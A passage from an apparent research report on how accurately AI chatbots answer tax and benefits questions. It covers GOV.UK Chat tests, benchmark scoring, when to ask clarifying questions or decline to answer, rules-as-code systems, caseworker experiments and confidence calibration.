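The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which campaigns for taxpayers who can't afford advice, tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that it fully and correctly answered whether £5,000 in bank interest requires a tax return. But when LITRG asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said that no capital gains tax would arise. That is wrong, because tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG couldn't see which passages the search had returned, so the test can't show whether the error came from retrieving the wrong page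 or misinterpreting the right one.

LITRG also asked the chatbot whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay the winter fuel payment, a benefit for heating costs. It answered no. The limit is £35,000, but it applies to total taxable income, so a pensioner with another £3,000 in rental profit would have to repay. Further down, the answer suggested checking whether income was over the threshold, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

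LITRG found an accuracy below 90%, though on a small sample and only for tax. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) notes that the tax expert Dan Neidle also reported misleading answers, on capital gains tax and on the income limits for tax-free childcare. People who test a chatbot tend to pick difficult questions, while the official average includes many easy ones, so a lower score than in the official pilots is to be expected.

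### General assistants and the CitizenQuery test

Many people put the same questions to a general-purpose assistant. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested how well 11 models knew British government guidance from their training alone. They created CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions with reference answers, from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. They tested most of the models on 7,355 of the questions, and the four ChatGPT models on a sample of 500.

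A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and judged whether the reference answer supported each one. The score combines two fractions:

- *Precision* is the number of supported claims divided by all the claims in the answer.
- *Recall* is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, with a maximum of 1.

The final score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so 1 is perfect. The table includes the models with the highest and lowest average scores when they received no sample answers.

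| Model | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

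Newer models have since replaced these. Half of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.96 or more, but its average was only 0.81. If 85% of its answers scored 0.96 and the rest scored zero, the average and standard deviation would roughly match the real ones. A user would then get a nearly perfect answer most of the time and a useless one about one time in seven. No model declined more than 2% of the questions, so most bad answers came without a refusal to warn the user.

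Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* gives examples of wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. GPT-OSS-20B answered that Guardian's Allowance requires the child to have died, when the benefit is for people who bring up a child whose parents have died.

The averages are hard to trust, however, because they are too high for such long answers. Suppose a reference has 12 facts, and a model states all of them plus 17 other claims, roughly Claude's average excess. If the reference supports only the 12, precision is 12/29, or 0.41, and the score is 0.59. To score 0.87, the model would need the reference to support about 22 of its 29 claims, although the reference contains only 12 facts.

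This could have happened because a few very long answers raised the average number of extra claims, or because several claims repeated the same fact in different words. The judge, the same small model that got the birth certificate wrong, may also have accepted claims that the reference didn't support. Majithia and colleagues report that people who checked samples found little overlap between claims and only minor disagreement with the judge, but don't give a rate of agreement.

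A more serious problem for anyone worried about omissions is that the formula's recall counts supported claims, not the facts they cover. An answer can state one of the 12 facts in 12 different ways, omit the other 11, and still get a perfect score. The researchers adopted the formula partly to stop models from raising their scores by repeating themselves, but the published version doesn't prevent this. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an answer includes the condition that decides the user's case.

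The reference answers are also machine-written. Another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, produced each question and its answer from a GOV.UK page. In one published example, an imagined user under 18 asks about an employer who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund. The reference answer gives a normal wait of three weeks for the money, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer provides bank details. The "but" makes no sense, since ten days is shorter than three weeks. After three people reviewed 100 of the question-answer pairs, the researchers changed their instructions to the model, but they don't report how many reference answers were wrong.

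Majithia and colleagues didn't compare answers directly with the official pages because, they explain, a page often contains many conditions for different readers, and only a sophisticated model could work out which ones apply to a particular question. They left this to the model that wrote the reference answers. If that model omitted an exception, a chatbot loses no marks for omitting it too, and may lose marks for an unsupported claim if it includes it.

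For the same reasons, the test is weak evidence on whether short answers are less accurate. The Open Data Institute, which led the research, reports that accuracy fell when researchers pushed models to be more concise. After the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored between 0.006 and 0.045 lower. Cutting a repeated claim can lower recall under this formula, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean the shorter answers were less accurate.

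In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects that included asylum support and voter ID. Humans scored the answers, many of which were accurate and reliable. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The second mistake leaves out a condition that almost every user could check, namely whether they live in England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

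## Asking for facts, declining to answer, or passing the question to an adviser

In many questions about benefits or immigration, the law is clear and the only uncertainty is about the user's circumstances, such as their age, where they live or which benefits they get. A chatbot can't find these facts on an official page, but it can resolve the uncertainty by asking the user. If it hedges instead, with a phrase such as "you may be able to", the user still has to work out whether the rule applies to them.

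Suppose a SNAP food aid applicant asks, "Can I deduct the bus fare to a medical appointment?" SNAP generally pays more to households with less countable income, so a deduction can raise the benefit. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, a household can deduct the part of its medical expenses, including reasonable transport costs, that exceeds $35 a month, but only for a member who is "elderly or disabled".

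The eCFR's *§ 271.2 Definitions* defines "elderly" as 60 or older and lists ten situations that count as "disabled", most of which involve receiving a particular benefit or pension. CalFresh Guide's *How elderly and disabled are defined*, which covers California's version of SNAP, explains that the local office cannot decide for itself that someone is disabled. A 45-year-old with a serious back injury and no disability benefit therefore can't deduct the fare.

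It is easy to ask the wrong question about this rule. "How old are you?" would mislead a 35-year-old applicant whose 70-year-old mother belongs to the household, because the rule depends on the patient's age. "Was the fare more than $35?" would mislead someone with $20 in fares and $30 in prescription costs, who can deduct $15 because the limit applies to the month's total medical costs. According to an archived page from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency responsible for SNAP, costs don't count if an insurer or someone outside the household pays them.

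The amount can also depend on the state. According to LSNC's *CalFresh medical deduction for medical travel*, a legal aid summary of 2019 guidance, California gave eligible households with more than $35 in monthly medical expenses a standard deduction of $120. An eligible household with $40 in monthly expenses could deduct $120 there, instead of $5 under the basic federal formula.

A chatbot could ask only, "Is the person who had the appointment 60 or older, or do they get a disability benefit such as SSI?" If the user says yes, the chatbot can state the other conditions in its answer: "Add up that person's medical costs for the month, including fares, and leave out anything insurance paid. You can deduct at least the part above $35."

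### What each response costs

The table compares ways of answering the fare question. All its figures are invented. Suppose 100 people ask, and 40 can deduct the fare. Each of those 40 who doesn't claim it loses $10 a month for a year, or $120. Each of the other 60 who does claim it loses $15 worth of time collecting receipts before the benefits office rejects the deduction.

| Response | What goes wrong (invented) | Loss for 100 users (invented) |
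|---|---|---|
| Flat "yes" | 60 people claim in vain | $900 |
| Flat "no" | 40 people miss the deduction | $4,800 |
| Conditional answer | 15% put themselves in the wrong group, so 6 miss the deduction and 9 claim in vain | $855 |
| One question, then "yes" or "no" | Everyone spends $2 worth of time, and 5% answer wrongly, so 2 miss the deduction and 3 claim in vain | $485 |
| Abstention | Half look no further, so 20 miss the deduction; the others find the right answer at no cost | $2,400 |
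| Referral to an adviser | Everyone spends $10 worth of time, and 20% give up, so 8 miss the deduction | $1,960 |

The loss of $10 a month is realistic for a household with $65 in medical costs. It could deduct $30, and MassLegalServices' *SNAP and the Medical Expense Deduction* gives a rule of thumb that every $3 less in countable income adds $1 of SNAP. Some households gain nothing, for example because they already get the maximum benefit. According to an undated fact sheet from NCOA, an American organisation for older people, about 14% of seniors enrolled in SNAP take the deduction, while 55% of eligible seniors would qualify for it. A wrong "no" would reinforce a mistake many people already seem to make.

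Asking one question costs least in the table, but other responses cost less under other assumptions. A flat answer is best when nearly all readers are in the same group. On a senior centre's website, where perhaps 95 of 100 people qualify, a flat "yes" would cost $75, while asking the question would cost $774.

A conditional answer is best when readers can easily tell which group they are in. If the rule depended only on age, and 5% of readers made a mistake instead of 15%, the conditional answer would cost $285. It also works in print, and it lets a 59-year-old see that the result will change on their next birthday. A chatbot that asks a question first can keep this advantage by giving the reason with the result, as in "No, because the patient is under 60 and doesn't get a disability benefit." Users may also notice from the reason that they answered the question wrongly.

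A question helps more when the condition contains a word that people are likely to misunderstand, such as "disabled", because the question can list the benefits that count. But each additional question takes more time. If two of the 40 had insurance that paid the fare, asking everyone about insurance would cost another $200 to prevent two futile claims worth $30, so it would be better to mention insurance in the answer. The Interactive Tax Assistant, by contrast, asks too few questions about facts that reverse the result.

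Referral makes sense when a wrong "yes" is expensive. If a failed claim cost $600, perhaps because the household had to repay benefits, asking the question would cost $2,240 and referral would still cost $1,960, because people who give up waiting don't make the claim. If a wrong "no" became more expensive instead, referral's disadvantage would grow, because eight people miss the deduction after referral and only two do after a question. An adviser is also useful when no simple question can settle the issue, such as whether a $90 taxi was a "reasonable cost" when there was a bus.

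Declining to answer is never the best response in these examples, but it could be if advisers were very hard to reach and users had another reliable source.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

A system must detect that it needs more information before it can ask a useful question. The Government Digital Service (GDS) added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat because people in the web pilot sometimes worded questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. GDS gives no answer rate from before this change, so the later rate of 88% doesn't show how much the clarifying questions helped.

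GDS designed clarifying questions for ambiguous queries, but a clear query can still leave out a fact needed to answer it. "Can I deduct the bus fare to a medical appointment?" has only one natural meaning, so a check for ambiguity might not flag it. Asking also slows the conversation, since GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to produce an answer in the pilots.

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested whether models notice missing facts. They worked with the Colorado department that handles unemployment benefits and had access to its training materials for the officials who decide claims. They wrote 250 questions and, in 56% of them, withheld one to four facts needed for the decision. Four AI systems received the relevant law and official guidance with each question.

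In one case, an employer cut a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quit within a week. The usual local rate was $32 to $38. Under the guidance, the cut is a good reason to quit only if the worker objected to it, and officials should also consider whether it applied to everyone in the same kind of job.

When the facts were complete, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When facts were missing, they detected this in only 15% of cases on average, and the best, GPT 5.2, did so in 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the claimant as ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with one missing fact were the hardest to detect. Sonnet and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about documents, each detected 7% of them. The fare question resembles these cases because it sounds complete and lacks only the patient's age or disability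 status.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, but other research found similar weaknesses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models filled in omitted facts without saying so and then answered 41.1% of the time. It also cites evidence that training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at declining to answer.

Recognising a gap and asking a good question about it seem to be separate skills. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, instructed models to ask a clarifying question and checked whether it was relevant and answerable. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, did worse at this than most general models, though it did relatively well on another part of the test. In *DLawBench* (2026), which simulates legal consultations, the model GLM-5.1 included 77% of the important facts in its final memo but scored 36% for asking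 the follow-up questions the case required and 33% for resolving the legal issues.

Tests like these need a simulated client who doesn't volunteer the missing facts. The tax test from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gives the model incomplete facts and a simulated taxpayer who answers only the question asked. Real users may instead answer a different question, guess, or leave.

### Fewer answers and fewer errors

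An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to decide when facts are missing. Afane and colleagues tried this and also built SPEC, a system that uses Sonnet 4.5 in several steps. SPEC first copies the relevant legal requirements from the guidance and turns them into a checklist. It then checks the case against each item, either quoting the words that satisfy the item or marking it as unaddressed. A third step reviews these judgements and can overturn them. SPEC decides the case only if no important gap remains, and otherwise names the missing facts.

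The table converts the published accuracy rates into approximate numbers of cases.

| System | Right decisions in 111 complete cases | Decisions made anyway in 139 incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 128 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with instructions to defer | 100 | 78 |
| GPT 5.2 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT 5.2 with instructions to defer | 75 | 14 |
| SPEC | 99 | 15 |

The instructions led GPT 5.2 to make about 83 fewer unjustified decisions, but also about 19 fewer correct ones. Sonnet lost no correct decisions but still decided more than half of the incomplete cases. SPEC did well on both measures, and its separate review step helped a lot. When the researchers merged that step with the one before it, SPEC recognised 70% of the incomplete cases, down from 89%.

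SPEC's designers wrote the test themselves, so SPEC may do less well on real claims. It also depends on official guidance that lists the facts to establish for each kind of case. But the method would suit a question like the one about the fare, where the checklist is short and the user can supply any missing facts.

A system's *coverage* is the share of questions it answers. A system that answers only when it is fairly sure has lower coverage and usually a lower error rate among the answers it gives. An agency can therefore improve its published accuracy by making its chatbot refuse more questions. CitizenQuery-UK showed that models answering without access to official pages rarely refuse, while GOV.UK Chat always refused to answer Which?'s inheritance tax question.

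A chatbot should be more cautious when the user could get a right answer elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a right answer is worth $100 to the user and a wrong one costs $100. If the user would otherwise get the right answer 80% of the time and no answer the other 20%, the chatbot should answer only if its chance of error is below 10%. If the user has nowhere else to go, it should answer whenever that chance is below 50%. But if a wrong answer would cost that user $900, for example by causing them to miss an appeal deadline, the limit falls to 10% for them too.

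A tool that declines to answer as often as is right for people with good advisers will decline too often for many people without one, unless its mistakes would be very harmful. The Centre for Homelessness Impact notes that people can struggle to get housing advice because services have limited capacity. It is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that assesses a person's situation and drafts letters to landlords or the council. The trial measures whether fewer people go on to need official help with homelessness, which should be a better measure of the answers' value than an accuracy score.

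Referring a user to an adviser can also affect how long other people wait. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models access to SNAP as a queue, in which a self-service channel can change waiting times. A chatbot could shorten the wait for an adviser by settling simple fare questions, or lengthen it by referring every fare question. GOV.UK Chat can't yet transfer users to an adviser. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to someone with access to their personal information, and GDS plans to connect users to the responsible department in the longer term.

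### Rules written as software

Question trees keep gaps from going unnoticed by requiring an answer to each question before they give a result. Early legal expert systems worked this way, and Afane and colleagues note that these systems deferred when a required fact was unavailable. But experts had to translate the law by hand, provision by provision.

*Rules as code* is a newer version of the idea, in which a government publishes its rules in an official form that software can apply directly. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand began the practice in 2018, and the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in a language called Catala. Most projects are still pilots and focus on rules with definite tests, such as those for benefit eligibility.

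A language model can serve as the interface to such a program without deciding anything itself. For the fare, it could work like this:

1. The user writes, "Can I deduct the bus fare for my mum's hospital visits?"
2. The model records that the expense is transport to treatment and that the patient is the user's mother.
3. The program marks each condition as true, false or unknown. It doesn't know whether the mother is in the SNAP household or how old she is, so it returns both questions.
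4. The model puts the questions into everyday words. The user replies that they applied together and that she is 72.
5. The program skips the disability test, because her age is enough, and asks for the month's medical costs and any reimbursement.
6. The user reports $50 in costs and no reimbursement. The program subtracts $35, and the model explains that the household can deduct $15.

The program always applies the $35 limit, but the model can still make mistakes before and after the program runs. In the second step it could record "my mum is disabled" as "receives a disability benefit", and in the last its answer could list the whole $50 as deductible. Developers can reduce the first risk by asking users to confirm the recorded facts, and the second by using fixed text for each result.

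The program also has to treat "unknown" differently from "false". In *NeSy-RAG* (2026), a language model turns government web pages into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and users declare yes-or-no facts about themselves. Prolog normally treats any statement it cannot prove as false. Unless the developer prevents this, a user who hasn't mentioned whether they receive a disability benefit could get the same result as a user who doesn't receive one.

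Writing the program takes the most work, and researchers have tried to automate it in several experiments. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes tests at Georgetown University with GPT-4o and SNAP policies. People first had to write a template of rules for the model to fill in. When the model filled it in from memory, it got none of the income or asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania or Texas. With retrieval from official manuals, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits for. The relevant text was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value.

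The Georgetown team then asked GPT-4o to write a program that decides who must register for work to get SNAP in Georgia. They tried a short prompt, a detailed one, and a sequence in which the model summarised the policy, outlined the logic and then wrote the code. The model dropped conditions during the sequence. Its summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register but omitted the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a young child. Its outline exempted all carers, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program didn't run. The detailed prompt worked best, but the resulting program still needed correction.

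Tax calculations show how much results have improved. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best model computed fewer than a third of American federal tax returns correctly, and the errors included wrong decisions about eligibility. In *Law And Order* (2026), Han, Takashima and colleagues used a language model to turn tax forms and their instructions into programs, and checked that each part of a program performed the calculation in the corresponding part of the form. The programs were right on all 51 returns set aside for testing, compared with 66% for the most advanced model working alone.

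That is strong evidence for coding rules that consist mostly of arithmetic and definite categories. Tax forms suit the method particularly well because officials have already divided the law into numbered boxes. The result provides less evidence about vague conditions, such as the "reasonable cost" of transport. Even a perfect calculation can start from a fact that the taxpayer misunderstood.

Coded rules are also easier to audit than a chatbot's answer. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes eligibility rules and cites the legal clause for each one, while separate software applies them. A reviewer can trace a decision back to the clause behind it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses coded rules to check the reasons that California's SNAP agency gives applicants for its decisions.

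### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The cost comparison assumed that advisers are always right. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how often advisers are right and whether a chatbot helps them. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers with an average of about four years' experience from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules.

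The questions came from a set of 770 that two experts had checked. They were meant to be difficult and drew on errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases. One of them, the fare question, came with a card describing the client. The deduction was valid for a senior but not for a younger adult without a disability.

Thirty-one caseworkers answered without help and got 49% right on average, while random guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

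Caseworkers scored 57% with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with one that was 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. Their scores levelled off once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, which the researchers call the "AI underreliance plateau". Above that level, caseworkers would have done much better by always following the chatbot's suggestions. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right.

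To measure the effect of individual suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions that had appeared with a wrong suggestion for some caseworkers. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do as well as they did without help.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
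|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

In Gosciak and colleagues' study, wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to 30%. Caseworkers already knew most of these answers, so wrong suggestions could lower their accuracy much more than right ones could raise it. On hard questions, a chatbot that was right only one time in five would still have helped slightly. The estimate for easy questions is rough because there were only four of them.

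For comparison, the best general model in October 2026 scored 77% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of helping people with SNAP. The top score reported in June, on an earlier version, was 71.7%. The questions are different, and models probably do better on easy ones, but a tool with this accuracy could plausibly help caseworkers with unusual cases and hurt their work on routine ones.

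Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and this rate didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. This explains both the plateau and the harm, because someone who can't recognise a wrong suggestion will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. The median time per question was also about the same with suggestions (37 seconds) as without (38 seconds).

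Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is overall, or quoting the policy so they can check its answers, but the experiment tested neither. It also asked caseworkers not to use search engines or manuals, which they might use at work. 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check, although their scores were not significantly different from those of the others.

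The results weaken the case for relying on advisers to prevent wrong answers, at least on difficult questions. If advisers were wrong a quarter of the time, roughly the error rate with the best chatbots, referral in the invented comparison would cost $3,100 instead of $1,960. But the experiment couldn't measure how well caseworkers notice a missing fact and ask for it, because the card gave them the client's age and disability status. That ability may be an adviser's main advantage over a chatbot.

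### Adviser tools in use

Caddy, a British tool for advisers, adds a second person to check the answers. The government's AI incubator developed it with local offices of Citizens Advice, a charity that advises people on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. An adviser sends a question through a chat program, and Caddy drafts an answer from approved sources. According to Stanford Justice Innovation, clients always speak to a human, and a supervisor must review every AI-generated response.

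The government case study *Caddy* reports a randomised trial in which supervisors forwarded 80% of the drafts unchanged and advisers had a checked answer in about four minutes. *Frontline services*, a later government page, states that Caddy halved response times. Advisers with access were also twice as likely to report confidence in their advice.

The case study adds that they were 1.5 times more likely to resolve the client's issue. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* is more cautious, reporting that advisers were more likely to *say* they could resolve it, and that the results come from more than 1,000 calls. None of these measures shows whether the advice was correct. Greater confidence is weak evidence of quality, given how poorly the Los Angeles caseworkers judged their chatbots.

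Caddy's supervisors had a chance to stop or correct the other 20% of drafts before an adviser saw them. The number of errors they missed is unknown. A supervisor who sees only the adviser's question and the draft may also be unable to tell that the client's age is missing, unless the form asks for it.

Another charity, the Money Advice Trust, uses AI to write letters that confirm what an adviser has told a client about debt. The trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports two pilots with more than 500 letters. Over 45% were ready to send, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These letters are easier to check than answers to new questions because the adviser has already asked for the client's facts and can compare the letter with the conversation.

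## From a model's confidence to a reader's belief

The caseworkers in Los Angeles could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one, and lay users have even less basis for judging. A chatbot could help them by marking the answers that are most likely to be wrong. This requires an internal confidence score that tends to be lower when the chatbot is wrong, wording that conveys the score, and readers who interpret the wording as intended. In experiments that have measured this, much of the information is lost before it reaches the reader.

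### Measuring a model's confidence

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat them as the model's confidence in each option. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model chooses C with a probability of 0.46, but a reader who sees the model's explanation puts the probability that C is correct at 0.95.

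A free-text answer has no single token whose probability measures the model's confidence in it. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words. Another is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The simplest is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. The last two methods also work with commercial models whose makers keep the probabilities private.

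Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of the answers with 90% confidence, and 70 of these are right. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence, and 55 are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

(100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.100 + 0.025 = 0.125

A perfectly calibrated system scores 0. ECE ignores the direction of the gap, so a system that was too modest could also score 0.125.

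*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, 125 right and 75 wrong answers make 9,375 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,150 of them and equal confidence in 4,575, so the AUC is (3,150 + 2,287.5) ÷ 9,375, or 0.58.

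A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If this one gave 62.5% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 0, because 125 of the 200 answers are right, but its AUC would be 0.5. Similarly, a notice under every GOV.UK Chat answer that "90% of our answers are accurate" might well be true, but it wouldn't help anyone identify the other 10%.

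Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. A developer who knows the results can relabel the 90% answers as 70% and the 60% answers as 55%. This lowers the ECE to 0, but the AUC stays at 0.58 because the answers are still in the same order.

### Recent models on trivia questions

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring two recent models' confidence on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash answered about 91% of the questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 92%.

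| Source of the number | DeepSeek AUC | DeepSeek ECE | Sonnet AUC | Sonnet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Agreement with three more attempts | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Stated percentages did surprisingly well. However, each model made fewer than ten errors, so small differences in the table mean little. Repeated attempts did worst because the models often repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra attempts gave the same wrong answer. A chatbot that answers from official pages could repeat its mistakes even more often, since every attempt may draw on the same wrong page.

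Meyer and colleagues also found that rephrasing the request for confidence moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. A chatbot that hedged when its confidence was below 80% would therefore hedge on somewhat different answers depending on how its developer had worded that request, which users never see.

Even on trivia questions, the automatic marking rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet. Such marking errors make a model look overconfident. The problem would be greater in tax law, because an answer key written from IRS publications could penalise a chatbot for pointing out that a court had allowed a deduction like Mrs Watkins's.

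Meyer and colleagues warn that calibration may not carry over to specialised subjects, so an AUC of 0.94 on trivia does not predict the AUC on benefits or immigration questions. The Colorado test on unemployment claims gives some reason for pessimism, because the AI systems usually failed to detect missing facts. They should have expressed doubt in those cases, but the test doesn't yield an ECE or an AUC. The closest legal evidence on readers' confidence is Cauble's survey, in which people who misunderstood tax guidance were about as confident as people who understood it.

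### Why models sound sure

Some of the confident tone probably comes from how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper, nine used this kind of scoring, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know".

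Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting points for errors. For a threshold *t*, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), or nine points at 90%. A model that is 80% sure would then average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. At 95%, it would average 0.95 − (0.05 × 9) = 0.5 points, so it should answer. The same odds apply to the user who could miss an appeal deadline because of a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the application and the user.

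The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the confident tone comes from these tests. Another likely cause is that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Steyvers and colleagues suggest a third cause, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation sounds assertive even if the choice was close. Both would affect the wording more than the model's internal confidence estimate, which would explain why a model can have a fairly good estimate and still write as if it were certain.

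Right-or-wrong tests also give no credit for asking a clarifying question, which was the easiest response to the question about bus fares. In that invented example, 40 of the 100 people could deduct the fare. A chatbot that told all 100 "I am 40% sure you can" would be perfectly calibrated, but asking one question would remove most of the doubt. Kalai and colleagues leave this kind of error out of their theory because nobody can detect it from the question and answer alone.

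### What readers make of an ordinary explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches readers. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and showed each one 40 questions with a model's answers. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and all the models are now old.

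In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models normally produced.

| Model | Type of question | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at judging the models' answers, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging answers on that subject. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this error may not be typical, because the study used questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

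In the second experiment, the other 179 people saw explanations that included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations also came in three lengths. The typical long version had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the hedge.

As intended, people believed "not sure" answers least and "sure" answers most. But they also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and hedge, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

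This complicates adding conditions to a legal answer. The precise answer for an H-1B worker is five times as long as the bare "yes", so if length alone persuades readers, a long answer that lacks one condition could mislead more people than a short one. But the extra text in the experiment was justification, whereas "if the government got your employer's request and the fee before that day" gives the worker something to compare with their own case. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding conditions has the same effect as adding justification.

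The researchers also estimated what would happen if a model's hedges matched its internal confidence. They kept only the responses from the second experiment in which the hedge happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-probability answer. Among these responses, readers' calibration and discrimination were clearly better than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation, and no participant used a system whose hedges always matched its confidence.

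Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. In the exam experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched hedges didn't improve these choices, because someone who doubts a physics answer still needs to know some physics to correct it.

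### Hedges that send people to check

When readers have little else to judge by, an answer's phrasing can greatly affect whether they rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a simulated trivia task in which people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, too few to reliably compare similar phrases such as "fairly sure" and "pretty sure".

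In an older experiment, *I’m Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of those groups, half of the answers began with a hedge.

| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
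|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
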